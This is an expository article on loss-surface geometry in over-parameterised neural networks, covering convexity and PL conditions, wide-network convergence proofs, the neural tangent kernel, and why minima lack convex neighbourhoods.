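# Local convexity near the minima of over-parameterised neural networks, and how far convex optimisation theory applies to deep learning

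## What local convexity is and what convex theory guarantees

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, its weights, which turns an input such as a photograph into an output such as a label. Training means searching for weights that bring the outputs on a set of examples close to the known answers. The loss measures the remaining mismatch in a single number. Sun, Li and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks*, write it as an average over the $n$ training examples:

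$$L(w)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(y_i,\,f(w;x_i)\big)$$

Here $w$ is the list of all the weights, $f(w;x_i)$ is the network's output on input $x_i$, $y_i$ is the correct answer, and $\ell$ measures the difference between the two. When the network predicts a quantity, $\ell$ is usually the squared error. For two classes labelled $+1$ and $-1$, a popular choice is the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-yz})$, where $z$ is the output. Cross-entropy extends the logistic loss to many classes.

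Gradient descent starts from random weights and repeatedly moves them a little way downhill:

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\,\nabla L(w_t)$$

The gradient $\nabla L$ points in the direction of steepest increase, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the step length. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from one random example or a small batch, so each step takes less computation but is noisier.

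Optimisation theory has precise results about gradient descent when the loss is convex, which roughly means bowl-shaped. A neural network's loss is not convex, yet gradient descent trains networks well. A common explanation is that training ends in a region where the loss is locally convex, so the classical theory applies there even though it fails elsewhere. How far this is true depends on what "locally convex" means, and people use the phrase in at least three ways.

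### Curvature and the definitions

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. The functions $w^2$ and $w^4$ are convex; $\sin w$ is not. For a differentiable function the same property has a second form, in which every tangent stays below the graph:

$$L(u)\ \ge\ L(w)+\langle\nabla L(w),\,u-w\rangle\quad\text{for all }u,w$$

The angle brackets denote the inner product of two vectors.

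The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives. With one weight it is a single number, so the Hessian of $w^4$ is $12w^2$. With many weights, its eigenvalues give the curvature along a set of perpendicular directions, and a negative eigenvalue means that the surface curves downwards along that direction. A twice continuously differentiable loss is convex on a ball exactly when its Hessian has no negative eigenvalue anywhere in the ball. In the strict sense, a loss is locally convex at a point if it is convex on some ball around that point. The sharpness at a point is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian there.

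Strong convexity further requires curvature of at least some fixed $\mu>0$ in every direction, at every point. The function $w^2$ is strongly convex with $\mu=2$, but $w^4$ is not, because its curvature falls to zero at $w=0$. A strongly convex loss has exactly one minimiser. Garrigos and Gower (2023) show in *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods* that a function is $\mu$-strongly convex exactly when subtracting $\frac{\mu}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$ leaves a convex function. Weight decay, which adds a multiple of $\lVert w\rVert^2$ to the loss, therefore makes any convex loss strongly convex. It makes a non-convex loss strongly convex only if the added curvature is larger than the magnitude of the loss's most negative curvature.

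A loss is $\beta$-smooth if its gradient changes by at most $\beta$ times the distance moved, which keeps all Hessian eigenvalues between $-\beta$ and $\beta$. Neither smoothness nor convexity implies the other. For example, $\sin w$ is 1-smooth but not convex, while $w^4$ is convex but not $\beta$-smooth for any $\beta$, since its curvature grows without limit.

### What follows from convexity

On a convex surface, the slope at one point gives information about the whole surface. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, identifies this as the main reason why convex problems are tractable. It adds that network losses generally lack this property, so a small gradient need not mean a nearly optimal network. If the gradient of a convex loss is zero at $w$, the tangent inequality above reduces to $L(u)\ge L(w)$ for every $u$, so every stationary point is a global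 minimiser. Ye (2026), in *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning*, proves without derivatives that every local minimiser is also global, because if a lower point existed anywhere, points on the line towards it would have lower loss than the supposed minimum, however close to it they were.

The minimisers of a convex loss also form a convex set. If two points both attain the lowest loss, no point on the segment between them can have a higher loss, so every point on the segment is also a minimiser. The set can be infinite, as in linear regression with more coefficients than data points, but it cannot be a curved line or surface.

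Then there is the learning rate. For a $\beta$-smooth loss, Garrigos and Gower derive a bound on what one step of gradient descent does:

$$L\big(w-\eta\nabla L(w)\big)\ \le\ L(w)-\eta\Big(1-\frac{\eta\beta}{2}\Big)\lVert\nabla L(w)\rVert^2$$

The bracket is positive exactly when $\eta<2/\beta$, so any such step lowers the loss unless the gradient is already zero. The proof uses only smoothness, so the same rule also lowers a smooth non-convex loss. Convexity adds only the guarantee that descent leads to the global minimum instead of an arbitrary stationary point.

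The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) illustrates the limit on the learning rate $\eta$ with a quadratic loss of two weights, with curvature 12 along one axis and 1 along the other. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the first coordinate by $1-12\eta$ and the second by $1-\eta$, so it converges from every starting point only if both factors lie strictly between $-1$ and 1, which requires $\eta<2/12\approx0.167$. At $\eta=0.17$ the first coordinate flips sign and grows by 4% at every step. The best constant learning rate is $2/13$, which shrinks the distance to the minimum by a factor of $11/13$ at each step. The sharpness of a network loss differs from place to place, so the rule "keep the learning rate below 2 divided by the sharpness" applies only locally, and no single $\beta$ sets the limit everywhere.

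Even on a convex loss, the plot of loss against step number need not be convex. *Are Convex Optimization Curves Convex?* (2025) proves that the plot is convex for step sizes up to $1.75/\beta$, and gives examples where it is not for step sizes between $1.75/\beta$ and $2/\beta$, although the loss still falls at every step. A training curve that drops slowly and then faster is therefore weak evidence that the loss is non-convex.

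The last guarantee is speed. For a convex $\beta$-smooth loss and a step of at most $1/\beta$, Garrigos and Gower prove

$$L(w_t)-L^*\ \le\ \frac{\lVert w_0-w^*\rVert^2}{2\eta t}$$

where $L^*$ is the lowest loss and $w^*$ a minimiser. Halving the guaranteed error takes twice as many steps. (The limit of $1/\beta$ is a convenience of the proof, as the lecture notes *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* (2026) point out, and larger steps also work.) With strong convexity the squared distance to the minimiser shrinks by a factor of at least $1-\eta\mu$ per step. Optimisers call this linear convergence, because the logarithm of the error falls along a straight line.

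The condition number $\kappa=\beta/\mu$ determines the speed of convergence. Each step of plain gradient descent multiplies the error bound by $1-1/\kappa$. Nesterov's accelerated method, which evaluates the gradient a little ahead of the current position, multiplies it by $1-1/\sqrt{\kappa}$. With $\kappa=10{,}000$, cutting the bound a thousandfold takes about 69,000 steps of gradient descent or about 690 accelerated steps. These quantitative predictions will be useful later for testing how nearly convex a real training problem is.

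### More weights than equations

Fitting a training set amounts to solving a system of equations in which the weights are the unknowns. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2021), in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, count one equation for each output on each example. A training set of 50,000 images in ten classes gives 500,000 equations, so a network with several million weights is over-parameterised for it. They warn that the largest language models are a less clear case, because they train on so much data that there may be about as many equations as weights, and an exact solution may not exist.

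Interpolation means that the network solves the system, so it fits every example exactly and the loss is zero. For strongly convex losses, the number of SGD steps needed to reach an error $\varepsilon$ under Garrigos and Gower's bound normally grows like $1/\varepsilon$, up to a logarithm, because the gradients of individual examples still differ at the minimiser and keep perturbing the weights. Under interpolation, every example's gradient is zero at the solution, so these perturbations shrink as SGD approaches it, which restores linear convergence.

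Interpolation also simplifies the Hessian. Write $F(w)$ for the vector of all the network's outputs on the training set, $J(w)$ for the matrix of their first derivatives, and take the squared loss $\frac12\lVert F(w)-y\rVert^2$. Differentiating twice gives two terms:

$$\nabla^2L(w)=\underbrace{J(w)^\top J(w)}_{\text{Gauss-Newton matrix}}+\ \sum_i\big(F_i(w)-y_i\big)\,\nabla^2F_i(w)$$

The Gauss-Newton matrix is what the Hessian would be if the network were linear in its weights. It has no negative eigenvalues, because its curvature in any direction $v$ is $v^\top J^\top Jv=\lVert Jv\rVert^2\ge 0$. Other losses add a factor between $J^\top$ and $J$, but the matrix still has no negative eigenvalues as long as $\ell$ is convex in the outputs, as the logistic loss and cross-entropy are.

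The remaining term multiplies each prediction error by the curvature of the corresponding output. Both can be positive or negative, and all the negative curvature of a network's loss comes from this term. The term is small when the errors are small or the network is nearly linear in its weights. Where the network interpolates, the errors are zero, so the term is zero too. The Hessian there has rank at most $n$, the number of equations, so with $m$ weights at least $m-n$ of its eigenvalues are zero.

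Sun and colleagues use the toy loss $(ab-1)^2$, which is about the smallest possible over-parameterised network, with two weights, $a$ and $b$, and one equation, $ab=1$. At the minimiser $(1,1)$, the eigenvalues of its Hessian are 4 and 0. Slightly further out, at $(1.1,1.1)$, they are about 5.26 and $-0.42$. The error $ab-1$ is now positive, so the second term makes the zero eigenvalue negative.

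### Conditions weaker than convexity

Proofs about non-convex losses often assume only the conditions from convexity that gradient descent needs. Four such conditions recur in work on neural networks. In the table, $w^*$ is one chosen minimiser, $w_p$ is the minimiser nearest to $w$, and each inequality must hold for every $w$ in the region under study.

| Condition | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
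| Star-convexity | $\langle\nabla L(w),\,w-w^*\rangle\ge L(w)-L^*$ | The tangent inequality holds towards $w^*$, though perhaps not between other pairs of points |
| One-point convexity | $\langle\nabla L(w),\,w-w^*\rangle\ge0$ | The downhill direction never points away from $w^*$ |
| Restricted secant inequality | $\langle\nabla L(w),\,w-w_p\rangle\ge\mu\lVert w-w_p\rVert^2$ | The pull towards the nearest minimiser grows at least in proportion to the distance |
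| PL condition | $\tfrac12\lVert\nabla L(w)\rVert^2\ge\mu\,(L(w)-L^*)$ | The gradient is small only where the loss is close to its lowest value |

Some authors define "one-point convexity" with the stronger right-hand side $\mu\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2$, which makes it a restricted secant inequality towards one fixed point.

The PL condition dates from 1963, when Boris Polyak used it to prove linear convergence and Stanisław Łojasiewicz published a related inequality. *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition* (Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt, 2016) gave the condition its current name and showed that it is weaker than the main alternatives to strong convexity. Their retrospective, *The Polyak-Łojasiewicz Paper* (2026), refines this ranking. For smooth functions, strong convexity implies the restricted secant inequality, which implies the PL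 condition, and neither converse holds.

None of the four conditions implies convexity. The function $x^2+3\sin^2x$ satisfies both the restricted secant inequality and the PL condition, although its second derivative ranges from $-4$ to 8. *Exponential Convergence for Distributed Smooth Optimization Under the Restricted Secant Inequality Condition* (2019) notes that the secant inequality also allows multiple minimisers, although it makes every stationary point a global minimiser.

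With the PL condition in place of convexity, the convergence proof takes two lines. By the one-step bound above, a step of $\eta\le1/\beta$ lowers the loss by at least $\frac{\eta}{2}\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2$, and by the PL condition this is at least $\eta\mu(L-L^*)$. Each step therefore multiplies the excess loss by at most $1-\eta\mu$, much as for a strongly convex function. The proof doesn't depend on the gradient's direction. Karimi and colleagues construct a two-dimensional "toilet flush" function on which the downhill direction can lead away from the solution, yet gradient descent still spirals in at a linear rate.

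The PL constant $\mu$ can be so small that the guaranteed rate is useless in practice. The PL condition gives plain gradient descent the same kind of guarantee as strong convexity, but it is too weak on its own to guarantee Nesterov's accelerated rate. It also cannot hold over the whole weight space of a standard network, because such networks have stationary points with a loss above the minimum, which the condition rules out. A regional version is more realistic, as the toy loss shows. Half its squared gradient equals $2(a^2+b^2)$ times the loss, so it satisfies the PL condition with $\mu=2$ wherever $a^2+b^2\ge1$. At the origin the condition fails, because the gradient is zero and the loss is 1.

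### Three claims under one phrase

The mildest thing that "trained networks end up in locally convex regions" can mean is that the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue at the minimiser. This is always true, provided the loss is twice continuously differentiable there. If an eigenvalue were negative, a small move along its direction would lower the loss, and the point would not be a minimiser; Ye gives the proof. Since it holds on every such surface, however rugged, finding it in a network is no evidence of convexity. (Networks built from the ReLU function, which has a kink at zero, need extra care, because the Hessian does not exist at the kinks.)

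A loss whose Hessian has zero eigenvalues at a minimum may or may not be convex nearby. Convex functions can have flat directions, as in the straight-line fit with too many coefficients, but a zero eigenvalue can also turn negative a short distance away. *Design Criteria for SGD Preconditioners* (2025) describes the geometry near the minimisers of network losses as "rarely strictly convex", with many eigenvalues close to zero.

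A much stronger claim is that the loss is convex on a whole neighbourhood of the minimiser. The toy loss is not convex on any neighbourhood of any of its minimisers. They lie on the curve $ab=1$, and the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue wherever $ab>1$, even arbitrarily close to the curve. Liu and colleagues prove that over-parameterised systems are typically not locally convex either, because their sets of minimisers are curved.

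Some theoretical work assumes local convexity instead of proving it. *Contextual Bandit Optimization with Pre-Trained Neural Networks* (2025) assumes a "convex basin" around the minimiser, so it must also require that SGD starts inside the basin and bound the probability that it escapes. Even where local convexity holds, it helps only the runs that reach the basin and stay there.

Practitioners often have in mind that training behaves as if the loss were convex, with a steadily falling loss, predictable step limits and rates of the right form. This can be true even where the loss is not convex on a neighbourhood of the minimiser. On the toy loss, gradient descent from $a=2$, $b=0$ with a learning rate of 0.1 takes the loss from 1 to 0.04, 0.001 and 0.00002 in three steps. The Hessian of this loss is free of negative eigenvalues exactly when $ab$ lies between $1/3$ and 1. The run starts outside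 this band, at $ab=0$, and its first step lands inside, at $ab=0.8$, after which $ab$ climbs towards 1 without passing it. The loss therefore looks convex along the path after the first step, although the minimiser it approaches has no convex neighbourhood.

The same confusion can arise from proofs. *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization* (Allen-Zhu, Li and Song, 2018) calls the loss of a very wide network "almost-convex", but the term refers to a region around the random starting point, and the paper's bound there is on the gradient.

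Cross-entropy loss may have no minimiser for these results to apply to. For example, the loss $\log(1+e^{-w})$ in a single weight $w$ is convex, but its slope is negative everywhere, so it falls towards zero as $w$ grows without reaching it. The same happens to a network with a linear last layer once it classifies every training example correctly, because doubling the last layer's weights doubles every output and lowers the loss on every example. Repeated doubling brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero, but the loss never equals zero, so no finite setting of the weights is a global minimiser.

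Without a minimiser, the first two claims have no point to refer to, and exact interpolation happens only in the limit. The PL condition also weakens, because the squared slope of $\log(1+e^{-w})$ shrinks faster than the loss as $w$ grows. Garrigos and Gower note that logistic functions typically satisfy the condition on every bounded set but not on the whole space. Weight decay restores a minimiser, because the penalty eventually exceeds any reduction in loss from larger weights. It also makes the one-weight loss strongly convex. For a network, it guarantees that a minimiser exists but not that the loss is convex around it.

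## Proofs that very wide networks reach zero training error

Neural networks have guarantees that resemble those of convex optimisation, but only for networks much wider than anyone trains. In November 2018 three papers proved that gradient descent from random weights brings the training loss of a wide enough deep network as close to zero as desired. *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2018) covers smooth activation functions. *Stochastic Gradient Descent Optimizes Over-parameterized Deep ReLU Networks* (2018) and the paper by Allen-Zhu and colleagues cover ReLU, the function $\max(0,z)$, which switches a neuron off when its input is negative. Allen-Zhu and colleagues call the loss "almost convex".

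### The network and the theorem

Allen-Zhu and colleagues study a network with $D$ hidden matrices of size $m\times m$, where the width $m$ is the number of neurons in each layer. A random input matrix turns the input into $m$ numbers, and a random output matrix turns the last hidden layer into $k$ outputs. All the matrix entries start as independent normal random numbers, with variance $2/m$ in the input and hidden matrices.

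Gradient descent then changes only the hidden matrices. This restriction is deliberate. If all layers train together, training can in some settings behave as if only the last layer moved, and that problem is convex because the output is linear in the last layer. According to the paper, the result also holds when every layer trains.

These proofs make only weak assumptions about the data. Every input has length 1, and any two inputs are at least $\delta$ apart. Some separation is necessary because no network can fit two different labels for the same input. The labels only have to be bounded, so the proofs also cover randomly assigned labels.

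The loss is a sum of squared errors:

$$L(w)=\tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert f(w;x_i)-y_i\rVert^2$$

Up to constant factors, the proof takes

$$m\ \ge\ \frac{n^{24}D^{12}k\log^5 m}{\delta^8},\qquad T=\frac{n^6D^2}{\delta^2}\log\frac1\varepsilon$$

With this width, gradient descent brings the loss below $\varepsilon$ in $T$ steps, except with a probability that shrinks faster than any power of $m$. Gradient descent therefore converges linearly, as it would on a strongly convex loss. SGD also converges linearly, as it does on strongly convex problems under interpolation.

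The same argument covers other losses, as well as simple convolutional and residual networks (the latter add each layer's input to its output). For cross-entropy, it gives perfect accuracy on the training set after about $n^6D^2/\delta^2$ steps. Training does not need to reach a minimiser, which may not exist for cross-entropy, because every training example is classified correctly once the loss falls below a small constant.

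### Why each step removes a fixed fraction of the loss

The proof works inside a ball around the random starting weights $w_0$. A point $w$ is in the ball of radius $\omega$ if no layer's matrix has changed by more than $\omega$ in spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. If $\omega$ is small enough, at most an inverse polynomial in $n$, $D$ and $1/\delta$, then with high probability every $w$ in the ball satisfies the paper's Theorem 3:

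$$c\,\frac{\delta m}{kn^2}\,L(w)\ \le\ \lVert\nabla L(w)\rVert^2\ \le\ C\,\frac{Dnm}{k}\,L(w)$$

Here $c$ and $C$ are constants. The lower bound means the gradient is nonzero wherever the loss is positive, so the ball contains no saddle points or poor local minima.

A large gradient does not by itself guarantee progress, because the surface may bend upwards within the length of a step. For a smooth loss, the one-step bound of convex theory handles this. A ReLU network is not smooth, so Theorem 4 supplies a weaker substitute, which the authors call semi-smoothness. For any change $v$ no larger than the radius of the ball,

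$$L(w+v)\le L(w)+\langle\nabla L(w),v\rangle+C\omega^{1/3}D^2\sqrt{\tfrac{nm\log m}{k}}\,\sqrt{L(w)}\,\lVert v\rVert+C\,\tfrac{nD^2m}{k}\lVert v\rVert^2$$

The last term is the usual smoothness term, and the one before it accounts for the kinks in ReLU. The ReLU term and the gain from descending are both proportional to the length of the step, so taking shorter steps does not make the ReLU term smaller relative to the gain. Only a small factor $\omega^{1/3}$ can, which is why the weights must stay very close to where they started.

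Now take $v=-\eta\nabla L(w)$. By the lower bound on the gradient, the step gains at least $\eta\,c\,\delta m/(kn^2)$ times the loss. By the upper bound, the kinks cost at most about $\eta\,\omega^{1/3}nD^2m/k$ times the loss, leaving out logarithms, and the curvature costs about $\eta^2n^2D^2m^2/k^2$ times the loss. A learning rate of order $k\delta/(n^4D^2m)$ keeps the curvature cost below the gain, and a radius of order $\delta^3/(n^9D^6)$ does the same for the kinks. What remains is

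$$L(w_{t+1})\ \le\ \Big(1-c'\,\frac{\delta^2}{n^6D^2}\Big)L(w_t)$$

with another constant $c'$.

All of this holds only while the weights are in the ball, so the proof must also show that they never leave. The gradient shrinks with the loss, so the steps get shorter geometrically, and their total length is at most about $n^3\sqrt k/(\delta\sqrt m)$, again leaving out logarithms. This bound doesn't depend on the learning rate, because a smaller rate makes each step shorter but requires proportionally more steps.

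The path length therefore shrinks like $1/\sqrt m$ as the network gets wider, while the permitted radius hardly depends on $m$. Setting the path length equal to $\delta^3/(n^9D^6)$ and solving for $m$ gives the width in the theorem, $n^{24}D^{12}k/\delta^8$. As the paper notes, the large exponents come from the kinks in the activation function, and it predicts much smaller powers for smooth activations.

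### Where the gradient bound comes from

Most of the paper's proof establishes the lower bound on the gradient. The first step is to track signals forwards through the random network. Multiplying a vector by a matrix whose entries have variance $2/m$ doubles its squared length on average, and ReLU then removes about half of it, so the length stays near 1 through all $D$ layers. For the backward signals, which carry the gradient, bounding each layer separately and multiplying the results gives a bound that grows exponentially with depth. The proof instead bounds whole products of layers, and this bound grows only as $\sqrt D$. It also shows that inputs $\delta$ apart remain about $\delta$ apart in every layer.

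These facts hold at $w_0$, but the proof requires them throughout the ball. Moving the weights changes which neurons are on for a given example, and each flip changes the gradient abruptly. A small movement can flip a neuron only if the neuron's input was already close to zero or if a large part of the movement goes into changing that input. Balancing these two cases shows that at most a fraction of about $\omega^{2/3}D$ of the neurons in a layer flip. The bound is proved for every point in the ball at once because the trained weights depend on the random initialisation.

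Each example contributes a large term to the gradient, but these terms could still sum to zero. To rule this out, the proof uses the example with the largest error and the neurons in the last hidden layer whose input is extremely close to zero on that example and clearly away from zero on all the others. About a fraction $\delta/n$ of the neurons meet both conditions.

They then split off a tiny random part of the weights. For each of these neurons, this part makes the neuron on or off for the chosen example with equal probability, and it changes nothing for the other examples. So one large contribution is either present or absent while the others stay fixed. The sum cannot be near zero in both cases, so it is large at least half the time. Adding up over roughly $\delta m/n$ neurons gives a squared gradient of order $\delta m/(kn)$ times the largest single error. The largest error is at least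 the average, which adds another factor of $n$ and gives the $n^2$ in the theorem. The idea comes from a proof by Yuanzhi Li and Yingyu Liang for networks with one hidden layer.

Semi-smoothness then follows from a property of ReLU. When a neuron's input changes, its output changes by the same amount multiplied by a number between 0 and 1. That number equals the neuron's old on-or-off value (1 or 0) unless the neuron flips. Few neurons flip, so the change in the network's output is almost linear in the change in the weights.

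### What "almost convex" means here

Up to constants, the lower bound in Theorem 3 is the PL condition with $\mu=\delta m/(kn^2)$, restricted to a ball around $w_0$. The PL condition does not imply convexity, and Allen-Zhu and colleagues do not prove that the loss is convex anywhere in the ball.

The ball is centred on the random start, not on a minimiser. Since the loss goes to zero along a path inside the ball, the ball contains a global minimiser. An over-parameterised network often has infinitely many others, as E, Ma and colleagues (2020) point out in *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning*, and which one training reaches depends on the algorithm. The theorem covers only the minimisers near the random start.

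A small example shows the difference. Let the output be $f=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_j a_jb_j$, where the $m$ pairs of weights $a_j,b_j$ are all drawn from a standard normal distribution. There is one training value $y$, the error is $r=f-y$, and the loss is $L=\frac12r^2$. The squared length of the gradient of $f$ is $\frac1m\sum_j(a_j^2+b_j^2)$, which is close to 2 when $m$ is large. Half the squared length of the gradient of the loss is therefore close to $2L$, so the PL condition holds at these weights with a constant close to 2.

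The Hessian of $f$ has only the eigenvalues $+1/\sqrt m$ and $-1/\sqrt m$. For $m\ge2$, the lowest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian is exactly $-|r|/\sqrt m$. With a million pairs and an error of 1, the curvature of the loss is 2 in one direction and $-0.001$ in many others. This loss is not convex around any point with a non-zero error, whatever the width, but as the width grows the negative curvature becomes too weak to matter to gradient descent. Each weight starts with a size of about 1 and needs to change by only about $|r|/(2\sqrt m)$ to reach $f=y$.

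### The tangent kernel

The example works because the output is nearly linear in the weights over the distance that training has to cover. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) gave this idea its standard form in *Neural Tangent Kernel*. For a network with one output, the tangent kernel of two inputs is the inner product of the output's gradients at those inputs:

$$K(x,x')=\langle\nabla f(w_0;x),\nabla f(w_0;x')\rangle$$

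On a training set of $n$ examples, the neural tangent kernel becomes an $n\times n$ matrix $K$. If the network were exactly linear around its starting point, so that $f(w;x)=f(w_0;x)+\langle\nabla f(w_0;x),w-w_0\rangle$, fitting it with the squared loss would be linear regression with the gradients as fixed features. The loss would be convex, because only the Gauss-Newton part of the Hessian would be left. One step of gradient descent would turn the error vector $r$ into $(I-\eta K)r$, so the error along each eigenvector of $K$ would shrink at its own constant rate. The error along the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue shrinks slowest, and *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) identifies that eigenvalue as the one that sets the speed of convergence.

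A real network's kernel changes as its weights move. Jacot and colleagues proved that in the limit of infinite width, the kernel stays constant up to a bounded training time, so training is exactly this regression. Allen-Zhu and colleagues proved an approximate version for finite width. Their Theorem 5 applies when the weights are within $\omega$ of their initial values. In that region, the output's gradient, and therefore the kernel, differs from its initial value by a relative amount of order $\omega^{1/3}D^3$, and the output differs from its linear approximation by about $D^3\omega^{4/3}\sqrt m$.

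Gradient descent moves the weights by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt m$, and at that distance both errors shrink like $m^{-1/6}$. Under this bound, making the network ten times closer to linear requires making it a million times wider.

The theorem of Du and colleagues depends explicitly on the smallest eigenvalue $\lambda_{\min}$ of such a kernel matrix. The number of steps in the theorem is polynomial in $n$ and $1/\lambda_{\min}$. It is also exponential in depth for an ordinary fully connected network, but polynomial in depth for a residual network. The theorem covers gradient descent on the squared loss with smooth activations, but not SGD or ReLU.

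Allen-Zhu and colleagues object that the matrix is defined by a complicated recursion through all the layers, so readers cannot tell from the paper whether $1/\lambda_{\min}$ is polynomial in $n$. They also dispute the inference that residual connections bring an exponential improvement, because their own bounds for ReLU networks are polynomial in depth with or without residual connections.

For networks with one hidden layer, the two kinds of assumption are equivalent. In *An Improved Analysis of Training Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks*, Zou and Gu (2019) prove that the smallest eigenvalue is positive exactly when the inputs are separated, and that it is then at least of order $\delta/n^2$. An earlier result for one hidden layer, also with Du as first author, needs a width of $n^6/\lambda^4$, where $\lambda$ is this eigenvalue. Substituting the lower bound on $\lambda$ gives a worst-case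 width of $n^{14}/\delta^4$, which is closer to $n^{24}$ than the factor $n^6$ suggests.

### How wide is wide enough

Allen-Zhu and colleagues concede that their polynomials are large and might not apply directly to practice, and they did not try to tighten them. The training sets of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small labelled images, have 50,000 examples each, and $50{,}000^{24}$ is about $6\times10^{112}$. The theorem therefore requires far more than over-parameterisation, since a single hidden matrix of width 708 has more weights than CIFAR-10 has values to fit.

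Within a year, Zou and Gu lowered the required width in the same setting to order $n^8D^{12}k/\delta^4$, with about $n^2D^2/\delta$ steps. They proved a larger lower bound on the gradient and a smaller upper bound on the length of the weights' path. Both bounds enter the comparison that produced the exponent 24, so improving either one lowers it. For SGD, they still require a width of order $n^{17}$.

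*On the Proof of Global Convergence of Gradient Descent* (2021) shows that one layer of width $n^3$ suffices for $n$ training examples, and that the other layers can be narrower than $n$. It treats depth as a constant and assumes that the inputs are drawn at random from a suitable family of distributions. *Demystifying the Global Convergence Puzzle of Learning Over-parameterized ReLU Nets* (2022) cites a 2021 result that requires width of order $n^2$, and one by Kenji Kawaguchi and Jiaoyang Huang that requires order $n$ for analytic activations such as the sigmoid. Its own width requirement depends on the angles between the training inputs and is larger when inputs are nearly parallel.

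| Result | What has to be wide | Growth with $n$ | At $n=50{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and colleagues | Every hidden layer, ReLU | $n^{24}$ | $6\times10^{112}$ |
| Zou and Gu | Every hidden layer, ReLU | $n^8$ | $4\times10^{37}$ |
| *On the Proof of Global Convergence of Gradient Descent* | One layer, ReLU, random inputs | $n^3$ | $1\times10^{14}$ |
| Kawaguchi and Huang | Analytic activations | $n$ | $50{,}000$ |

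The last column omits constants, logarithms, depth and separation, so it shows only the rough scale. Still, the trend suggests that much of the width originally required came from the method of proof. The linear bound is fairly close to the widths used in practice, but it does not cover ReLU.

Stronger assumptions about the labels can also reduce the required width. *How Much Over-parameterization Is Sufficient to Learn Deep ReLU Networks?* (2019) shows that, for two-class classification, the required width grows only like a power of $\log n$ if some linearised network close to the starting point fits the training data well. Such a network can have far fewer weights than examples, so the result cannot hold for arbitrary labels. It depends on the data being easy to fit with the tangent kernel, which is plausible for some real tasks but has to be checked for each one.

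### Outside the ball

Allen-Zhu and colleagues say that training networks of ordinary width often takes the weights outside the ball these theorems cover, and they examined the loss there. They trained VGG19, a 19-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with standard code, using SGD with momentum. The learning rate started at 0.1 and fell to 0.01 at epoch 81 and to 0.001 at epoch 122, an epoch being one pass over the data. At epochs 5, 40, 90, 120, 130 and 160 they plotted the loss around the current weights along the gradient and along the direction of most negative curvature, which they found approximately after smoothing out the kinks. They repeated this with residual networks of 32 and 110 layers, on CIFAR-100, and on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels randomised.

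They conclude that following the gradient lowers the loss sufficiently, without needing a method that seeks out negative curvature, and that their two theorems seem to hold in practice beyond the region where they proved them. The plots support the claim about descent, but they are weaker evidence for the theorems, because six snapshots of the surface do not measure the constants in either bound. The plots are also not evidence of convexity, since the authors chose one axis specifically to look for negative curvature and argue that gradient descent does not need to exploit it.

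The theorems cannot extend to the whole weight space, whatever the width. If every weight of the last hidden matrix in the network of Allen-Zhu and colleagues is $-1$, every neuron in the last hidden layer receives a negative input and switches off, because the signals entering that matrix come out of a ReLU and are never negative. The output is then zero on every example, and no small change of the weights switches any neuron back on. The loss is constant around this point, so the point is a local minimiser with a positive loss. Such a point exists at every width. Sun and colleagues describe a less artificial case for sigmoid networks, in which any three or more distinct one-dimensional inputs can be given labels that produce a sub-optimal local minimum, however wide the network. Wide networks succeed because random initialisation starts them far from such points, so the guarantee depends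 on the starting point as well as on the loss.

Staying near the starting weights also limits what the hidden layers learn. Allen-Zhu and colleagues bound the change in the hidden layers' response to each training example by an amount that vanishes as the width grows. The network fits the data by adding up many tiny changes, and at the end of training its hidden layers respond to an image almost exactly as they did when they were random. Researchers call this lazy training, as opposed to feature learning, in which hidden layers come to respond to patterns that are useful for the task.

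The convergence theorem holds even for random labels, so it does not show that a lazily trained network predicts well on new examples. Allen-Zhu and colleagues argue that such a network generalises at least as well as its tangent kernel. Under certain assumptions about the data, *Generalization Error Bounds of Gradient Descent for Learning Over-parameterized Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) guarantees a test error of $\varepsilon$ with about $\varepsilon^{-4}$ examples and a width of about $\varepsilon^{-14}$. For an error of 10%, that means 10,000 examples and $10^{14}$ neurons per layer, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

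Allen-Zhu, Li and Liang soon went beyond the kernel picture by showing that three-layer networks can efficiently learn any function that a smaller three-layer network with smooth activations computes. Their proof works outside the almost-convex regime. Allen-Zhu and Li then proved a result for three-layer residual networks that no kernel method, using the tangent kernel or any other, can match. What these networks learn depends on changes in their hidden layers, so the almost convex loss of an almost linear network cannot explain it.

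## Proofs that over-parameterised minima are not locally convex

The theorems about very wide networks describe the loss near the random starting weights. But as mentioned earlier, Liu and colleagues showed that an over-parameterised loss is generally not convex on any neighbourhood of a global minimiser. Below, $m$ is the number of weights, $n$ is the number of equations, and $J(w)$ is again the matrix of first derivatives of the outputs $F(w)$.

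### A curved set of solutions

Solving $n$ equations in $m>n$ unknowns normally leaves $m-n$ degrees of freedom, so the solutions form a curve, surface or higher-dimensional set. If the loss were convex on a ball around a solution, the solutions in that ball would form a convex set, so a smooth curve or surface of them would have to be flat. Linear equations have flat solution sets, but non-linear equations usually have curved ones, so in general the loss is not convex on any ball around a solution.

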